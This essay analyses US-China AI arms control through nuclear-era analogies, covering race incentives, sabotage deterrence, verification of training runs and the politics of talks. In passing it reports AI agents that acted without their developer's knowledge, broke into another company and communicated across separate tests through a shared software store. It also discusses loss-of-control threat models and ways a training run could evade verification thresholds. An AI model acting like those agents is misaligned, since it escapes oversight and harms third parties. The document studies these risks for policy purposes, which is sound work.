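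The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents acted without its knowledge, resembles the Cuban missile crisis more than Hiroshima as evidence of danger. In October 1962 Soviet officers shot down an American plane without orders from Moscow, and Kennedy and Khrushchev saw that their forces could act without them. But both leaders already knew what their nuclear weapons would do. OpenAI's agents caused no catastrophe, so people who doubted that AI could cause one can go on doubting it.

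The break-in and other warnings still changed the politics. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Within a week, concern about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the presidents' September meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). Trump called such fears a conspiracy, and that month he also said that whoever wins AI wins.

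Chinese leaders have a further reason for doubt, because most of what the world knows about the break-in comes from an American company and from American investigators whose report the company could redact. The Soviet Union tested its own bombs, so it did not need to take Washington's word for what bombs could do. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) describes a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, Noah Smith (2026) argues that China needs to be "properly scared". Americans are badly placed to scare Chinese leaders, who will ask what Americans gain from it. Experiments by Chinese laboratories on their own agents would probably be more convincing.

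The American and Chinese governments both take the danger of AI seriously enough to put it on an agenda. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev each also had good evidence that the other was afraid. Xi cannot learn from Trump's public statements that Trump is afraid of AI.

### Would the winner be safe?

Nuclear victory was worthless because the loser could still destroy the winner. An AI far more capable than any human expert might change that by locating an enemy's missile submarines or designing a missile defence that worked, which would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods even if a superintelligent system had devised them. Other analysts expect spies to copy any breakthrough before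 its owner can exploit it.

The nuclear record partly supports these doubts. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years but never managed to use them to control the Soviet Union. However, AI already helps engineers build better AI, whereas an atomic bomb could not help its makers design the next one. A small lead in AI could therefore grow quickly, perhaps within months, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

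The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* considers the extreme case, in which the winner's monopoly could last almost forever. Each government would then rather launch an unfinished and unsafe system than let its rival launch first. The article calls this the "suicide region", because both governments know that the technology could ruin them and race anyway. The reasoning has a gap, because it assumes that the winner's system would do what the winner wanted. If a system has an even chance of escaping control, the government that launches it has only an even chance of gaining anything.

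That gap is the main subject of *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. It names three ways a race endangers the countries in it:

- A country can lose, since at most one can win.
- The race can start a war. Satellites can count missiles but not AI capability, so both sides may think they would win a fight. A government that expects to fall permanently behind may attack while it still can.
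- The winner can lose control of what it has built. Unsafe AI is quicker and easier to develop than safe AI, and a race takes time and researchers away from safety work. If developers disagree about the risk, the least cautious one decides for everybody.

A government confident of winning an AI race can discount the danger of losing, as governments in arms races often have. But loss of control would harm the winner too, much as Soviet retaliation would have harmed the United States even after an American strike had destroyed most Soviet missiles. The comparison is weaker on probability, because strategists could estimate how many people retaliation would kill, whereas AI experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely at all.

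Some people argue that the same danger is a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could stop and use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to slow down. The lead may also be too short. Chris McGuire, the former arms control official, puts it at six months to a year. According to China Books Review's *Before parity*, Anthropic's founder expects Chinese and open-source developers to reproduce the abilities of Mythos within six to twelve months. A country that gave up half of such a lead would gain three to six months to work on safety, which nobody yet knows how to ensure.

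The fear of losing can also outweigh caution. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

The triple-risk argument gives both countries good reason to prefer that neither races, but it does not follow that either should stop alone. If the United States stopped and China carried on, Americans would fall behind and still be exposed to a Chinese mistake. Rendall and his colleagues suggest that a government can share what it learns about safety without waiting for its rival. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authority. It lost little by doing so, since a stolen Soviet warhead could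 have killed Americans. Likewise, neither the United States nor China would gain if the other lost control of its AI.

They also doubt that a race has started, at least on the Chinese side. China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and the idea of a race comes mostly from Americans, including technology companies that benefit from it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) likewise argues that the competition isn't a race and that racing isn't worthwhile. If they are right, American officials could start a race by preparing for one. But a government's public behaviour is weak evidence of its plans. The Soviet Union signed a ban on germ weapons and soon afterwards set up a huge secret programme to make them.

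### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI) see another reason why neither country could expect to win. They expect that a government would fear for its survival if it saw its rival approaching superintelligence, and would wreck the project before it was finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes the likely methods as cyberattacks on data centres or, if those were not enough, physical attacks on the computers and their power supply. If each government knew that the other would do this, a bid for dominance would be pointless.

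The threat might not be believable. Cyberattacks might not stop a large project for long. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that its government could call harmless. Rendall and colleagues find such an attack hard to imagine for now, partly because many policymakers still think of superintelligence as science fiction. They add that a government might take the risk if its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself, as Kennedy risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba.

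Sabotage would also work differently from nuclear deterrence. A country that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, but one that sabotages an AI project has to act beforehand, on a guess about what a rival's computers are doing. It has reason to strike early, and the rival has reason to hide its best work or move it underground. By Jervis's reasoning, this is the most dangerous kind of rivalry, because attacking is easier than defending and a peaceful project looks the same as a threatening one. Accidents would add to the danger, since Beijing could mistake a break-in by runaway American AI agents for the sabotage it had been expecting.

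A RAND model of the race gives this worry some support. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of interactions, starting with a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once. In that version, they would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. Sabotage is the bad outcome here, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the threat of sabotage to prevent bad outcomes. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather have both countries restrain themselves, reassure each other and make their societies harder to harm. That would fit the logic of the second strike better, because a country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack to prevent it.

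### Does a deal require parity?

Even leaders who feared AI and saw no safety in winning might fail to agree because one of them was ahead. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls an agreement on AI development "exceedingly unlikely" for this reason. He thinks China still believes it can overtake the United States. He says two rivals have reached strategic arms agreements only at overall parity, or after one decided that it could not win and should settle for a disadvantage. He knows of no case in which unequal rivals regulated a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's overall advantage, or that held back the weaker side before it had given up. He therefore wants Washington to first convince China that it cannot catch up.

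The 1963 test ban contradicts the simple version of McGuire's rule. The American nuclear arsenal was then several times the size of the Soviet one, and the Soviet Union had not given up, since it went on to build hundreds of long-range missiles. McGuire counts the treaty among the agreements made at parity because it bound both sides equally and came after both had collected plenty of test data, but two countries can accept equal terms without being equally strong.

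It counts much less against his narrower claim about what unequal rivals have never done. The United States kept its lead under the 1963 test ban, and Soviet designers could continue testing underground. A weaker rival seems willing to accept a limit that still lets it catch up. Washington and Beijing might therefore agree on how developers work before they can agree on how far developers may advance AI. They could, for instance, ban hacking tests on agents that have any route to the outside world.

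McGuire's idea of parity is also very flexible. He finds it in SALT I, where each side's lead offset the other's, and in the ABM Treaty, where the Americans had better technology and the Soviets had built more. An analyst who can choose which strengths to compare can find parity behind almost any agreement two governments have accepted.

His main example of a side that had given up is the INF Treaty, and Gorbachev's private warning that his country would lose another round of the arms race fits this well. But Gorbachev conceded only one class of missile, and Soviet strategic forces still roughly matched American ones, so he could accept a poor bargain on numbers without leaving the Soviet Union defenseless. If China conceded the AI race, its nuclear weapons would protect it only as long as American AI could not disable them. Conceding could therefore be far more dangerous for China than the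 INF Treaty was for the Soviet Union.

That makes McGuire's advice risky. A Chinese government that believed it was losing for good might sign an agreement, but it might also try to steal American models, sabotage American data centres or take bigger risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports similar risk-taking in a laboratory game. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) also wants Washington to have leverage, through a threat of "throttling", but says China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that keeps it permanently in second place.

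Other writers draw almost the opposite lesson from inequality. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), a hawkish American research group, argues that China wants AI arms control because it is behind, and that it intends to cheat. The first claim has a precedent, since Moscow became keen to limit missile defences around 1970, when the United States had started building a better system. A 2025 article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both countries would then get powerful AI at about the same time and keep the balance between them. With less than a year between them, Washington and Beijing may be close enough for that argument to apply. But McGuire would say that neither has yet stopped hoping to win.

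### The payoffs behind the disagreement

Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is already the rational choice for both the United States and China. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), they argue that governments can limit that development in ways that others can verify and audit. Both parts appeared in Just Security, an online law journal.

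McGuire says that both governments put leadership in AI first and reducing its risks second, and he calls this rational. A government with those priorities would rather build alone than have both sides hold back, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the two countries faced the choice only once, Martin and Kelly's conclusion would hold only if each country valued joint restraint more than winning alone. Restraint can also be rational when the same players repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each can punish the other for cheating. But a country with a decisive lead would no longer have to fear punishment.

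Whether a government does better to race depends heavily on the value of winning. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 points to a government, winning alone is worth 4, and losing control of its AI is worth minus 100. If its rival is holding back, the government does better to hold back too once racing carries more than about a 1 percent chance of losing control. If winning would instead bring lasting dominance, worth 50 points, the government does better to race unless that chance is above 31 percent. Two officials who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about whether to race because they value winning differently.

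Published models differ in similar ways. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security by taking its own AI capability and subtracting its rival's, weighted by how intense the rivalry is. It treats defeat as an immediate danger and loss of control as a future one. A country that pauses for safety while its rival continues always becomes less secure by this measure, so both cut safety work to the minimum. This result follows from the measure, which leaves out disasters that would ruin both countries.

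The race experiment does include such a disaster. Before any risk is counted, two players who both develop AI unsafely earn 68 points for every 59 earned by two who develop it safely. The unsafe pair lose their advantage when the chance of ruin exceeds 9/68, or about 13 percent. Even above that level, unsafe development remains the more tempting choice in each round, so the players have trouble being careful together even though they know they would be better off.

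*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) adds the possibility of a "safe loss", in which the loser comes to no harm. For China or the United States, holding back would mean giving up some influence if it expected to survive second place, but everything if it expected to be conquered. The model's cost thresholds mark the points at which restraint becomes in a government's own interest. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, makes a similar case for a moratorium and treats whether the conditions for one exist today as a separate question.

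| Assumption | Favours racing | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The winner's lead | It lasts and brings dominance | Rivals soon copy or counter it |
| Second place | The loser is at the winner's mercy | The loser remains safe |
| Loss of control | It is unlikely, or a careful leader can prevent it | It is fairly likely and would ruin the winner too |
| Timing | Defeat could come soon, disaster much later | Disaster could come as soon as the breakthrough |

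Nobody can yet measure any of these things, so a government's choice depends on what its leaders believe. McGuire's ranking describes their behaviour in 2026 better than Martin and Kelly's does. Washington, for example, tightened its chip controls just before the Shenzhen meeting. But the ranking could still be unwise, because if a decisive lead is unlikely or the winner could not control its own system, both governments are risking a great deal for an advantage that may not exist.

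Better evidence about AI could therefore lead the rivals to hold back, but each would still need to know what the other was doing. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

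## Can the rivals check each other and keep talking about AI?

To gain that confidence, each government would have to see inside the other's AI industry, but what it learned could also help it win the race or plan an attack. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control.

### The cost of being inspected

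In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another watches it. The watcher must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. But it must not learn so much that it would rather use the information to attack or to arm itself than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating requires more access than the watched state can safely allow, the two cannot make a deal, even though both would gain from one.

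The more a government could gain by cheating, the more likely detection must be to deter it. In an invented example, a government gains 10 points if it cheats unnoticed and loses 5 if inspectors catch it, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passes two-thirds. If cheating would bring 50 points, as a decisive lead in AI might, with the same penalty, the chance of detection has to pass about 91 percent. If any inspection good enough to catch more than 80 percent of violations would also show the inspectors how to cripple the country's defences, the governments can agree when the gain is 10 points but not when it is 50.

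In this model, the temptation to cheat never prevents a deal on its own. If inspections revealed only violations, governments could add more inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

Inspections can go badly wrong when a rival misreads obstruction, as happened in Iraq. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, especially at his palaces and at the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also guarded his life, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Senior officials in Washington took his obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. If China refused to admit inspectors to a data centre, its reasons would be just as unclear.

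### Silos and data centres

In 1972 Soviet and American negotiators avoided most of this problem because satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. A similar proposal to freeze missile forces had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites.

Satellites could miss the mobile missiles that the INF Treaty banned, so the treaty needed inspectors. American officials found a way to limit what the inspectors saw at the Soviet missile factory. The inspectors would use a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but not how the permitted missiles worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 and also revealed little else.

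Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, say that no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Some researchers study what happens inside neural networks, but they cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. Because inspectors could not reliably check what a model might do, they would have to check how developers make it.

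Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Governments faced a similar problem between the world wars. They limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but could not agree on aircraft, because a factory making airliners could soon make bombers. Banning civilian aircraft as well would have made checking easier, but no government wanted to give them up. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes this as a general dilemma, since states want to restrain a rival's weapons without losing the civilian uses of the same technology. Limits on all large training runs would be easier to check than limits on military ones, but they would also hold back medicine and industry.

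### A threshold for training runs

Daley considers a possible agreement in which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on listed chips, and would ban undeclared runs above that level. Neither would have to stop developing AI. Daley thinks this could appeal to both if they expected to continue developing it, doubted that a short lead would last, and feared the burden of responding to a surprise. A government that expected a lasting monopoly would have no reason to give its rival advance warning.

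Each country's laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two countries would compare reported chip use with chip inventories. If the figures did not match, the secretariat could ask for a controlled visit. The governments would decide beforehand which breaches mattered and what the consequences would be.

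The first two columns of this table follow Daley's proposal. The other two list risks and gaps that arise from how companies train models.

| What the secretariat or rival could check | Who reveals it | What else might leak | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and their power supply | Mostly nobody, since satellites can see them | Targets for bombs or sabotage | What the chips are doing |
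| Logs of chip use | Laboratories and cloud companies | How efficiently a company trains, and when it will finish | Whether it has other chips |
| Cryptographic reports from the chips themselves | Owners of the chips | Less than full logs, if the design works | Whether someone has tampered with the hardware |
| Chip inventories | Operators and governments | The country's total computing power | Hidden or smuggled chips |
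| Controlled visits | The host government | Security arrangements and working methods | What happened before the visit |

A large training run is hard to hide in one place. Suppose the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which a 2023 American order required companies to report such runs. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a company would need about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts. If the company split the run evenly among ten sites, each would need only 4.5 megawatts, which would not stand out. The work might take longer, because the sites would have to keep exchanging data.

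Better software would also weaken the limit. If new methods halved the computation needed each year, a model that just reached the threshold today would need an eighth as much in three years, and its developer would no longer have to declare it. Developers can also improve a finished model through further training, perhaps in several runs that each stay below the threshold. The two governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more companies.

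Daley's main warning is that solving one of these problems can make another worse. A government that doubts its rival's figures will ask for fuller logs. Those logs would expose more of the rival's methods, so the rival has reason to withhold some. Opponents of the agreement can then point to the gaps and demand more access. Better AI tools would help inspectors find violations in the logs, but also extract secrets from them.

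Some former American officials openly value AI talks as a source of intelligence. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing. She said talking lets Washington see China's successes and failures in AI, and asked how the United States, if it shut itself out, would understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials who read this have good reason to limit what their experts say in the talks.

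A neutral inspector could reduce the leakage by reporting only whether each side was complying. But both sides would have to believe that the inspector's staff included no agents of either rival, and that would be hard to promise after the inspections in Iraq. Many chips are in other countries, whose governments would also have to cooperate.

Martin and Kelly are probably right that outsiders could audit limits on declared work at known sites. That might be enough for an agreement meant to give warning, because a government that missed one undeclared training run would usually lose time rather than its independence. A cap on AI capability would need much closer checking, since one hidden project could produce the decisive lead the cap was meant to prevent. Coe and Vaynman likewise point out that a limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less checking than a limit of zero.

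In a later book, Vaynman argues that rivals who expect deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification during a change of leadership or other domestic uncertainty. Gorbachev's acceptance of inspectors fits this argument well. But Xi has led China since 2012, so the argument gives little reason to hope for an early agreement on AI.

### Keeping the chip dispute out of the talks

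Even good monitoring would help little if one side stopped attending meetings whenever it was angry about something else. MacCarthy and Schonander would therefore exclude from the AI talks export controls on chips, China's open-source models, and Chinese access to American models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this kind of exchange, in which neither side bargains for concessions, "parallel" action.

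Keeping AI talks separate from other disputes is the opposite of Kissinger's linkage, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement shows that it can work. It doesn't require warm relations either. According to an article in War on the Rocks, governments have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calmer ones. Even McGuire wants to keep chip controls off the agenda.

However, a shared interest is not enough to keep rivals talking. The United States and China both want to keep nuclear material away from thieves and terrorists, and in 2016 they opened a centre for nuclear security outside Beijing. According to NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, their rivalry has since derailed official engagement on the subject. It could also stop talks about AI, where the two governments agree on much less.

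The AI channel is more exposed to trade disputes because Bessent and He Lifeng also handle trade. Xiao describes a dispute over the summer, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, whose abilities shocked Silicon Valley. People in Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had copied American models by training on their answers, a method called distillation. Bessent, who was about to lead the American side in talks on AI safety, then floated sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the Americans of double standards.

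Congress adds to the pressure. Some members want laws that would further restrict chip sales to China and Chinese use of American technology in other countries' data centres. A president who leaves chips off a meeting's agenda still cannot stop legislators from passing new restrictions the week before.

Xiao makes the smaller request that neither side impose new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington did almost exactly what Xiao asks both sides to avoid before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi met Trump anyway. This is mildly encouraging, but a summit also serves other purposes, and Beijing might have been less patient about a meeting of technical experts.

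Separation works best for exchanging warnings and advice. It would fail if the two countries tried Daley's agreement, because the secretariat would need a list of each side's chips. A Chinese company that had obtained chips in breach of American export rules would be reluctant to declare them to a body with American staff. The United States might have to promise not to use the list to enforce those rules, and Congress would probably resist such a promise.

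Protecting talks too well also carries a risk. NIPP (2026) argues that Washington becomes so attached to the arms control process that it hesitates to act on violations and keeps observing an agreement long after its opponent has stopped. The radar at Krasnoyarsk partly supports this, since American officials complained about it for years while the ABM Treaty stayed in force. But they did complain, and the radar never became a national missile defence. Two governments can keep a trade dispute out of AI talks and still respond when one of them breaks an AI agreement, particularly if they have settled in advance what counts as a serious breach.

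### Safety technology that rivals can share

A government can give a rival the basic idea of permissive action links, the locks against unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, in a few sentences. Teaching the rival to build a lock deep inside its warheads is much more delicate, because engineers on both sides would have to discuss how the warheads work.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States helped rivals with technology of this kind and when it failed to. His cases, as Hatz summarises them, include American cooperation with the Soviet Union, later Russia, and with China. He found that the complexity of the technology and the trust between the two sides mattered most. The two sides could share simple safety ideas with little contact, but more complex systems required close technical cooperation, which risked exposing secrets and so required more trust.

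Ding's finding qualifies the hopeful lesson that people often draw from the locks, because a country can want its rival's weapons to be safe and still find some safety technologies hard to share. Chinese-American cooperation was also very unequal. Hecker (2026) recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that when it began, after the political opening of the early 1970s, China was a latecomer eager to learn and the United States was pre-eminent. The two countries are much closer in AI, so each can teach the other more but also has more to hide.

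Some AI safety advice is simple enough to share without revealing how to build a better agent. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, an American expert could have warned Chinese laboratories that agents in separate tests might communicate through a shared software store. Methods for making a model follow instructions are riskier to share, because they may make the model safer but also make it more useful to an army.

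RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that Washington may be safer discussing how each side manages risks and reports incidents than discussing technical methods. MacCarthy and Schonander would go further and share techniques for keeping models under control. RAND's caution makes sense for a first meeting, but avoiding technical methods leaves out much of what would prevent an accident. The two sides could judge each item separately by how much the recipient would learn from it about building stronger systems.

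RAND also concludes from the locks that experts who have already worked together can cooperate more easily when governments need them to. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) likewise wants specialists to prepare verification methods now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and proposes an exchange between experts to do this. He thinks definitions are tedious but critical. For example, to use Daley's threshold, both sides would have to agree on what counts as a single training run.

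### Where the experts can meet

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading scientists from China and Western countries since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Like the scientists at Pugwash, they did not speak for their governments, so they could agree on dangers more freely than diplomats but could not commit anyone to respect the red lines.

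Xiao focuses more on getting such knowledge to officials. She describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities understand the newest systems while governments have the power to act in a crisis. She proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and compare methods for testing and releasing models and for reporting incidents. Agencies in each country would also name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis channel.

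She also wants places where researchers can disagree openly, online or in third countries such as Singapore. Chinese and American scientists have fewer chances to meet than before, and some fear that taking part could make later travel harder or cause trouble for their employers. Scientists who expect to be interrogated at the airport will probably say only what is already public. To make these venues safe, both governments would therefore need to make promises about visas and prosecutions.

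Xiao thinks the main obstacles to cooperation against misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals are political, since expert groups already discuss the technical questions. This is probably true of misuse, but less true of checking a rival's AI development, because experts still lack the instruments to do it.

Unofficial contacts can continue when official ones fail. American and Chinese experts met at the nuclear security centre near Beijing on 28 and 29 July 2026, in a dialogue that began in 2018. NTI, which helped organise it, says the participants still find plenty to agree on. Official channels were still closed, though, so the experts could keep discussing ideas but couldn't put them into practice.

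The two approaches would work better together. The scientists' red lines name specific acts that governments could ask each other to report, and Xiao's contact points would give them someone to report to. Without a common list, an official taking the call might not know whether an AI system that had copied itself was an emergency or an ordinary software fault.

### Governments and the companies that build AI

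The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles they agreed to limit, but private companies build most frontier AI. Each rival government would therefore have to make its own companies keep any promise it made to the other.

The American government showed in June 2026 that it has considerable power over an AI company and can use it quickly. Three days after Claude Fable 5's release, it ordered restrictions on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing Fable 5 from the public altogether. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), officials had pressed Anthropic to disable both models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China.

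That power is limited. The order concerned access to finished models and did not restrict what Anthropic could train or use internally. In July the administration was still talking with companies about voluntary standards for new models, and Congress was only debating mandatory ones. OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking another company that month, so an order to prevent such an attack would have achieved little by itself. To keep a promise to China about training, Washington would need reliable records from inside the laboratories, and probably a law requiring them.

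Beijing has more formal control. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required companies to register chatbots and similar services with the authorities before offering them to the public. Companies also respond to official warnings. In 2026 a national database of software flaws reported an alleged backdoor in Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude. This suggests that the state can influence which AI tools a large company uses, but stopping a secret or profitable training run would be harder. American officials would also have trouble telling whether a Chinese company had disobeyed Beijing or followed its private instructions.

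Open models are harder for either government to control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and alter the model without the developer's knowledge. In July the US government was considering limits on American companies' use of Chinese open models such as Kimi K3. Such a rule could change which models those companies use, but it could not remove copies already on computers around the world, so an agreement would have to apply before the weights are published.

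Both governments have reasons to resist that. Most leading Chinese models are open, which helps them spread at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to treat pressure on these models as an attempt to hold China back. The American government has also encouraged open models for their strategic value. Open models have some safety benefits too. According to Xiao, defenders used an open Chinese model from the company Z.ai to help contain the agents at Hugging Face.

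### The price of consent

A government that can control its companies may still need to win over its generals, legislators and business leaders. American presidents have often gained consent to arms control by backing weapons programmes. Kennedy promised the Joint Chiefs extensive underground testing in return for their support of the test ban. In 1972 Laird, the defence secretary, tied his support for the Moscow agreements to money for a new missile submarine and a new bomber. To get New START through the Senate in 2010, President Obama promised more than $80 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons laboratories and factories.

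In exchange for supporting an AI agreement, the Pentagon might want more computing power and military AI, companies might ask for lighter regulation, and senators might demand tighter chip controls on China. These concessions could do more harm than the earlier ones. Kennedy's underground tests continued the arms race, but they did not put the fallout back into the air. If a president won support for a warning agreement by agreeing to faster AI development, there could be less time to respond to the warnings. Tighter chip controls would put part of the burden on China, which might then refuse to sign.

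Kennedy's promises of better detection and readiness to resume testing suggest a safer kind of concession. A president could offer money to detect hidden training runs, protect American models from theft and keep critical services working during an AI attack. These measures would reduce the damage from Chinese cheating without requiring more powerful models, but they might not satisfy companies that wanted fewer rules.

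China has no independent senate, but its leaders may also have to satisfy the armed forces, ministries and companies that benefit from the AI race. Outsiders know little about what those groups would demand. An American negotiator could therefore agree to terms that looked equal without knowing what China's leaders had promised those groups for their support.
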